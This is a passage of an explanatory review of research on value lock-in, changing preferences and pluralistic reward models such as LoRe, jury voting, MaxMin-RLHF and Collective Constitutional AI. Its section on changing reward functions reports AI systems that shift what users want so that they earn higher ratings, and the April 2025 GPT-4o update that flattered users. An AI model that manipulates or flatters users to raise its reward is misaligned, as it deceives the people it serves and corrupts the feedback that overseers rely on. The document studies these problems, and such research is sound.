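Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out when it would grow. In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI learns from the users' estimates. The users don't realise that the AI's estimate already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence again.

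Let $\lambda_1$ be how much the AI trusts each user and $\lambda_2$ how much each user trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as one's own evidence. Each time information passes from the users to the AI and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is more than 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Errors in the first few rounds then decide the outcome, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, this happens if both levels of trust are slightly above 0.1.

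That low threshold depends on the AI adding up users' reports as if they were independent. If it averaged them, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the product would equal $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. Their model also applies most naturally to factual beliefs, because it assumes people are measuring a true number, and there is no such number when they disagree about how to treat an ageing parent.

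They also simulated the process in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, and also played an expert they consulted, whose opinions came from the group. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four topics. But the simulated people received no evidence from outside the group, and the researchers told them how much to trust the expert. Because the same model played every part, its biases may also explain some of the agreement.

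### Did real users' messages become more alike?

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

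If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever OpenAI replaced a version with one trained on newer data. On their main measure, it did so at all three replacements they could study, but other measures gave mixed evidence for the last GPT-3.5 replacement.

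A third analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for date, language and other differences. All six measures of diversity declined after version changes, two of them significantly. The decline in the main measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence for lock-in. A new version of a chatbot can change what people use it for without having learned anything from them, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks the range of subjects, not opinions. If a million people asked about abortion and disagreed completely, their messages would look uniform.

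### Nine centuries of text

Real changes in values take longer than the period any chatbot dataset covers. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses historical writing to test alignment methods. It trains versions of Llama 3 on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and uses them in place of people from those times. In its three tasks, an alignment method has to keep up with the changing values, predict later ones, or interact with a simulated population that also learns from the AI's output. The last task represents the lock-in loop.

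The simplest approach is to retrain on each century's preferences. The alternative is to extrapolate the trend and train on a forecast. With DPO, retraining did best at keeping up with preferences and at predicting them. A forecast that allowed for changes in the trend did best when the AI and the population influenced each other (39.0 against 36.7), but its lead over the best alternative, retraining with RLHF, was tiny (39.0 against 38.6). Some forecasting runs with RLHF damaged the language model so badly that the researchers couldn't score them.

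ProgressGym describes these results as exploratory. The loop is built into its setup, so it can compare responses to lock-in but can't show that lock-in happens. More than 99% of the documents are in English, which leaves out most of the cultural variation that matters here, and the historical models reproduced known trends in values only to a limited extent. The scoring for prediction and for the loop also rewards closeness to later centuries. That treats later values as better, which is plausible for the abolition of slavery but isn't true of every change.

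### How long would an assistant hold people back?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. The simulation represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, and another point represents the values that best suit current social conditions. As conditions change, people gradually adapt to them. People are also influenced by their neighbours and by their assistant, which draws them towards its model of their past values.

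For one person and steadily changing conditions, the equations have an exact solution. The person trails behind by

$$\text{lag}=\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\ \text{steps}$$

where $w$ is how fast the person adapts, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person. With the simulation's standard settings ($w=0.05$, $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces it to 24. An assistant that updates quickly therefore does little harm in this model.

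An assistant that never updates is closer to a fixed reward model. If $\lambda$ is set to zero in the same equations and the other settings are unchanged, people's values move at only a third of the speed of the conditions around them, so they keep falling further behind. If the assistant updates, even slowly, and conditions stop changing, people's values eventually catch up completely. In that case, the "lock-in" in the simulations is a delay, though it could be a long one.

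Tomašev and colleagues also warn that distinct cultures could merge into a single average. In their basic model, this happens because people imitate their neighbours. The assistants don't cause it, since their influence disappears once conditions settle. In an extension, the developer gives every assistant the same values, which draws the cultures together even without imitation. The extension is the most relevant version to a shared reward model.

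All these strengths and speeds are assumptions, and a step doesn't correspond to any particular length of time. The model also treats adaptation to current conditions as good by definition. If a society began to persecute a minority, an assistant that kept people close to their earlier values would count as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one.

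### The case against constant updating

An outdated reward model can be updated by continuing to learn from users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how this can go wrong when the system can influence what users want.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over three rounds, converting him earns the system −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, although he would have refused beforehand, and the ratings will make him look satisfied.

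Using only Bob's original preferences avoids that result but causes another problem. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer collects his preferences, the system will keep showing him content that promotes them, and will push him back toward them if he begins to doubt. Retraining from time to time may not help, because if he still believes, he will say he wants more of the same.

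Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find a flaw in each. The table shows five.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's, moment by moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user's, looking back at the end | The same, and the user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's, as it was at the start | The system serves values the user has left behind |
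| The user's, as it would have developed without the system | The system can't aim to improve on that development |
| Every version of the user who could result | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable action |

They suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, and an answer can win by flattering them. Making the system plan less far ahead isn't a general solution either, because a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if it drives users away later.

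The examples are constructed, so they don't show how often real systems influence people in this way. Not all influence is bad, since people use tutors and therapists to change. But the choices people make after being influenced can't show whether the influence was welcome.

In one real case, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The next day, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

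In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company released it because trials with users had good results. Those trials measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and how much people used the model. People who enjoyed being flattered would have raised the same figures in both training and testing.

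OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. It also lasted only days, which is too short to show that the model had changed what anyone wanted. But the new signal came directly from a huge number of current users, and OpenAI judged that adding it made the model worse, a problem that an existing reward signal had been preventing.

Developers can update a reward model without relying only on feedback from people their chatbots influence. They could record the date of every comparison and regularly show some old pairs of answers to new annotators in each country, including people who rarely use chatbots. If preferences changed in the same way among frequent and infrequent users, the chatbot would be an unlikely cause. If only frequent users shifted towards the chatbot's usual answers, the developer would have a reason to investigate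 before training on their choices.

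## Can many people's preferences be kept separate and updated?

Collecting new comparisons and refitting a reward model costs money each time, and the refitted model still gives each answer one score for everyone. A separate reward model for each person would avoid averaging people's preferences, but few people will ever compare enough answers to train one. Researchers have therefore tried to let people share most of a reward model and differ only in a small part, and that part would also be cheap to update.

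How much it can help to keep people's preferences separate depends on how they disagree. If 70% of people always prefer answer A and the rest always prefer B, tailoring the answer to each user can satisfy everybody, while giving everyone the same answer satisfies at most 70%. If each person picks A seven times out of ten, tailoring by user doesn't help at all. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues for personal reward models with the example of a 51–49 split. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, and picking an answer at random disappoints everyone about half the time.

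### A few shared functions and a list of weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, propose low-rank reward modelling. It replaces the single score with a few scoring functions that everyone shares and a short list of weights for each person:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_i(x,y)$ is person $i$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R_1$ to $R_B$ are the shared functions, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight person $i$ gives to function $k$. Each person's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

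Suppose one function scores replies for practical detail and another scores them for attention to family. A user asks whether to take a job in another city. Reply A compares salaries and rents, and scores 3 for detail and 1 for family. Reply B asks how the user's parents would manage, and scores 1 for detail and 4 for family.

- **Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2** gives A a score of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and B a score of 1.6. The gap is 1, so she picks A about 73% of the time.
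- **Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8** gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 3.4, and picks B about 88% of the time.

Developers fit the functions and each person's weights together, rather than choosing the functions in advance. They use the Bradley–Terry loss and a record of which choices came from the same person. The resulting functions may not match simple categories such as detail or family.

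When a new person arrives, the functions stay fixed and the method estimates only her weights. In the example, it has to estimate just one number, because the two weights add up to 1. The replies tie when the weight on detail is 0.6, so if she picks B, her weight on detail is probably below 0.6. Bose and colleagues gave each new person 9 comparisons in a test with simulated users, 50 in one with annotators of Reddit summaries, and about four in one with PRISM's participants.

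Barreto and colleagues independently propose much the same design. They prove a limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, part of this gap can remain however many comparisons each one makes, while recruiting more annotators shrinks it towards zero. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many annotators to many comparisons from each. Each annotator still needs to make more than one comparison, though, because a single choice contains very little information about someone's weights.

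### Do the weights capture anything personal?

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71% of new PRISM participants' choices, compared with 61% for a model trained on everyone's choices together. These figures are unreliable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found a bug in the published code, which stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list. The list format added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the rejected answer by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy in their tests fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general reward model it was built on. They report that the bug appears to explain the higher published figures, based on correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

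They then built their own version, which splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. It also allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes. On 200 annotators from Community Alignment, typically with 225 comparisons each, it was 3 percentage points more accurate than the general reward model. But setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so almost all of the gain came from the population average.

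Eldagla and colleagues fitted the functions to 140 annotators, then estimated personal weights for 60 new annotators from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. The personal weights never did better than the population's average weights, and with five comparisons they did 1.2 points worse. Personal weights gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. With 60 artificial users whose tastes often conflicted, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. When the researchers added two opposed preferences to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences. All the tests on real data used one reward model's internal representation of the answers, which may leave out some of what people care about.

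Other tests suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to LoRe. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on individual users' data were worse at choosing among candidate product reviews than one model trained on everyone's. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

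These results don't show that people want the same things. Someone may want practical advice about jobs and religious comfort about grief, and a fixed list of weights on reward functions would capture that only if one of the functions happened to fit the pattern. But a developer shouldn't assume that a handful of choices is enough to learn a user's preferences.

### A jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses personal reward models to make decisions for a whole group. The method has three stages:

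1. **Fit the personal reward models.** The developer collects a large set of comparisons and fits shared functions and personal weights, as in LoRe.
2. **Hold a vote.** A language model writes several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the system gives.
3. **Add new jurors.** When values may have changed, new people judge a small selection of the original comparisons. The developer fits their weights over the same functions and adds them to the pool of jurors.

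The third stage takes little compute because neither the language model nor the functions need retraining. The vote also makes it easier to see how the system handles disagreement, since the developer has to choose a voting rule and an auditor can check the ballots. Ordinary RLHF applies something like a Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

Freedman tested the voting and the fitting of jurors on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values Freedman set by hand. Three-quarters of the sixteenth-century group were traditionalists who cared strongly about authority and purity, and 70% of the twenty-first-century group were progressives who cared most about care and equality. The experiment also used six ready-made shared functions instead of learning them. These were based on a psychological questionnaire about the moral concerns of care, equality,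 proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

The fitted weights ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the simulated people's true weights 86 to 91% of the time. Juries of 30, drawn either from one century or equally from three, then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and compared four voting rules. With jurors from one century, the most frequent winner was the same under every rule in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. With mixed juries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions.

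On gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries' result depended on how much the rule relied on first choices. Plurality, which elects the answer with the most first choices, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest, most often picked the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, though on marriage it won fewer than half of the draws. The Borda count and the Copeland rule usually picked the twentieth-century jury's favourite. The rules probably differed because the sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other far more than the others did, so their first choices were concentrated on one answer. Instant runoff can also eliminate a compromise early if few people rank it first.

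Freedman favours instant runoff because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result, which is useful when a language model writes the candidate answers. Yet in this experiment, with only ten sixteenth-century members on a jury of 30, it most often chose a sixteenth-century answer on gender equality.

The simulation shows how the parts fit together, but it can't show whether this method can represent real people's values. Freedman also co-wrote the study that found no reliable benefit from personal weights on PRISM and Community Alignment. If personal weights add nothing beyond the average, 30 jurors will cast nearly the same ballot, and the voting rule will hardly matter.

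### How closely can the jury follow the population?

To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors at every time step and dropping those recruited more than a set number of steps ago. The difference between the jury's values and the population's then has a limit:

$$W_1(\hat\mu_t,\mu_t)\ \leq\ \text{estimation error}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of values in the population at time $t$, $\hat\mu_t$ is the distribution in the jury, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. Jurors stay for $\omega$ steps, and $\delta$ is the most the population can move in one step. Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change their rankings, so only the direction of the weights matters.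 On this scale, two people can be at most 2 apart.

Suppose the developer recruits monthly and the population moves by at most 0.02 a month. Keeping jurors for a year adds at most 11 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.11 to the limit, and keeping them for five years adds at most 0.59. A longer stay also reduces sampling error by making the jury larger, but at the rate Freedman expects, halving that error with six functions would take about 32 times as many jurors.

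The theorem doesn't guarantee the right answer, because a small difference in the jury can change the winner of a close vote. Developers also don't know $\delta$ in advance, and the evidence on preference drift gives little basis for estimating it.

### What if people start to care about something new?

The limit covers only values that the fixed functions can express. Suppose the functions again measure practical detail and attention to family, and people start to care whether a chatbot claims to have feelings. Two replies each score 3 for detail and 1 for family, but in one of them the chatbot claims to be sad. Each juror scores the two replies equally, whatever her weights, so adding jurors cannot make the system prefer one.

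The error in the theorem could be close to zero even if the fixed functions miss part of what a person cares about, because Freedman describes each person by the weights on those functions that best match her true preferences and leaves out the rest. The method can therefore track people who come to care more about equality and less about authority, as in the simulation, but it can't track a new concern that the functions don't represent.

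A developer could look for this problem by holding back some of the new people's choices and checking whether the weights fitted to their other choices predict the held-back choices as well as earlier people's weights predicted theirs. But the new people judge a selection of the original comparisons, and the answers in those comparisons may not differ on the new issue, so the check would also need current questions. If the predictions were worse, the developer would have to learn new functions from another large set of comparisons, which the method is meant to avoid.

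### Matching the split in opinion

LoRe and the jury both need to know which choices came from the same person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without this. They train a small set of reward models, each with a share of the total weight, and aim for

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)-p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]\leq\varepsilon$$

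where $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\hat p$ is the combined weight of the reward models that do. The average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the reward models split exactly as people do.

In the earlier example of a grieving user, 60% of people rank the answers secular, mixed, religious, and 40% rank them mixed, religious, secular. Two reward models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the split on every pair of answers, which no single set of scores could do. Three equally weighted reward models can reproduce a majority cycle, although each has a consistent ranking.

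Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the accuracy required, not the size of the population. The idea resembles polling. Copying the preferences of 25 people drawn at random would give an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. They also prove that extreme reward models can be removed with a limited loss of accuracy. But these theorems only show that a good set exists. Finding a perfect one is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they train each new reward model on the errors left by the earlier ones.

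They tested this on four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other reward models. Sets of two to four reward models matched the splits on new prompts better than any single reward model could. The comparison treats each reward model's preference as all or nothing, so a single one gets a 60–40 split wrong by 40 points. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% for that pair, so a single reward model isn't necessarily worse at predicting disagreement. The comparison is more relevant to chatbots trained with a weak penalty, which mostly give the highest-scoring answer.

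A set of reward models can match a population's preferences on every pair of answers and still miss people's favourites. Suppose half of a population rank three answers ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them BAC and half CAB. A set of reward models split evenly between BAC and CAB would therefore be perfectly calibrated to the first population, but none would put A first, even though half the population does. Halpern and colleagues note that only richer data, such as full rankings, could prevent this.

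### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, produce one language model for everyone but judge it by the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. To find the groups, the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains her choices, retrains each reward model on its annotators' choices, and repeats. It then trains the language model, concentrating at every step on the group with the lowest average score.

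To show the need for this, Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on different mixtures of two groups, both played by GPT-4.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a 2:1 mixture, the reward model was already no better than chance for the minority. The MaxMin language model's answers beat those of the model it started from 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. Ordinary RLHF won 56% and 52% of the time with an even mixture, and 55% and 45% with a 10:1 mixture. The even mixture is the fairer comparison because MaxMin also learned its groups from evenly mixed data. The test used only 50 prompts, so some of the difference may be chance.

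In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. MaxMin produced reviews that were both. Those preferences are easy to satisfy together, but a reply to a grieving user can't be both wholly secular and wholly religious.

At its best, the method produces a language model whose lowest group score, after the penalty, is at least as high as any other model's. But we can't tell from comparisons which group is worst off, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change its choices. Suppose a secular reply is worth 2 to one group and 0 to another, and a mixed reply is worth 1 and 2. The mixed reply wins, because its lowest score is 1 and the secular reply's is 0. If we add 10 to all the second group's scores, the secular reply wins, because its lowest score is now 2 and the mixed reply's is still 1.

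Group size also has no influence, so a group of 1% counts as much as a group of 99%. This protects a minority with reasonable wishes, but it gives the same power to a minority with harmful wishes.

### Principles the public can rewrite

All these methods infer values from choices. Constitutional AI instead gives the judging model a list of written principles, and members of the public can help write the list. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written rules are easier for people to understand and oversee than traditional training methods.

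In 2023, the Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The group was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on the resulting principles. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the comparison model and performed equally well on other tasks. Less bias doesn't by itself show that the people who chose the rules would prefer the model.

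OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec, a document it had already written to describe how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed some passages in response to the disagreements, but it decided which changes to accept. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people. A thousand people is also a small sample of the world, since it would include about 14 Egyptians if it matched the world's population.

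Written principles can deal with a new concern more easily than a fixed set of functions. If people object to chatbots that claim to have feelings, someone can add a sentence about it, which everyone can read, argue about and later remove. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document partly for this reason.

However, people can agree on a principle but interpret it differently. Nearly everyone might vote for "be respectful", although some would want a chatbot to correct an elder's mistake politely and others would want it to stay silent. The model that applies the principle then uses an interpretation that reflects its own training. Looking for rules with broad support also leaves out the most divisive questions, where a single reward model does worst.

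A written list of principles normally produces one model for everybody, as it did in the American project. Anthropic has suggested that the same process could serve particular communities, each with its own principles. This would keep groups' preferences separate and in readable form, but members of a community would still disagree.

### Objections to personal models

**Without a record of a new user's choices, developers may guess her values from her country.** *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open models could predict the spread of survey answers in 131 countries. Describing groups within each country by age, gender, religion and other traits, and generating several viewpoints for each group, gave better predictions than naming only the country. With Qwen3-14B, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.28, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving every group equal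 weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size, so part of the gain may simply come from more varied predictions.

Even a perfect national prediction can hide large mistakes about groups within the country. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group support a proposal. A model that reverses the two groups still predicts the national figure of 50% exactly, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. LoRe avoids guessing a person's preferences from her country because it learns from her choices. Experiments by Eldagla and colleagues suggest that the population's average weights are the safer guess until she has made many choices.

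**Personal models may confirm users in their views.** A reward model fitted to one person's choices can learn which opinions she likes to hear as well as which style she likes. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small partly to avoid such echo chambers. But even with only two models, one for each side of an argument, every user can pick the one that agrees with her.

A developer could score accuracy the same way for everyone and let personal weights affect only matters such as length and tone. This is difficult because the learned functions are unlabeled, and one function may mix tone with opinion. The LoRe experiments measured how well a model predicted people's choices, but didn't track whether personalized answers changed users' beliefs.

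**Personal weights may reveal private information.** Anyone who has a person's eight weights and the shared functions can predict choices she never made. For example, they could score a religious and a secular reply with her weights and guess her faith from the difference in scores. Barreto and colleagues point out that training needs only an anonymous code for each annotator, which hides names but still links all of a person's choices. Halpern and colleagues' method needs no codes, but it can't adapt to a new user without asking her something. With LoRe, a developer could keep each user's weights on her own device, since they take up almost no space.

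**Some decisions need one answer for everyone.** Freedman's examples include online moderation and organ exchange. A forum can't both delete a post and leave it up, and a hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining preferences is useful when a system has to choose an action. Keeping preferences separate here only postpones the disagreement until the vote, and someone has to choose the voting rule.

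The same applies when an answer affects people other than the user. If a man wants advice on pressing his wife to give up her job, a reward model fitted to his choices gives her wishes no weight and may favour such advice. Developers therefore need some rules that personal weights can't override, and they can't use personal reward models to decide what those rules should be.
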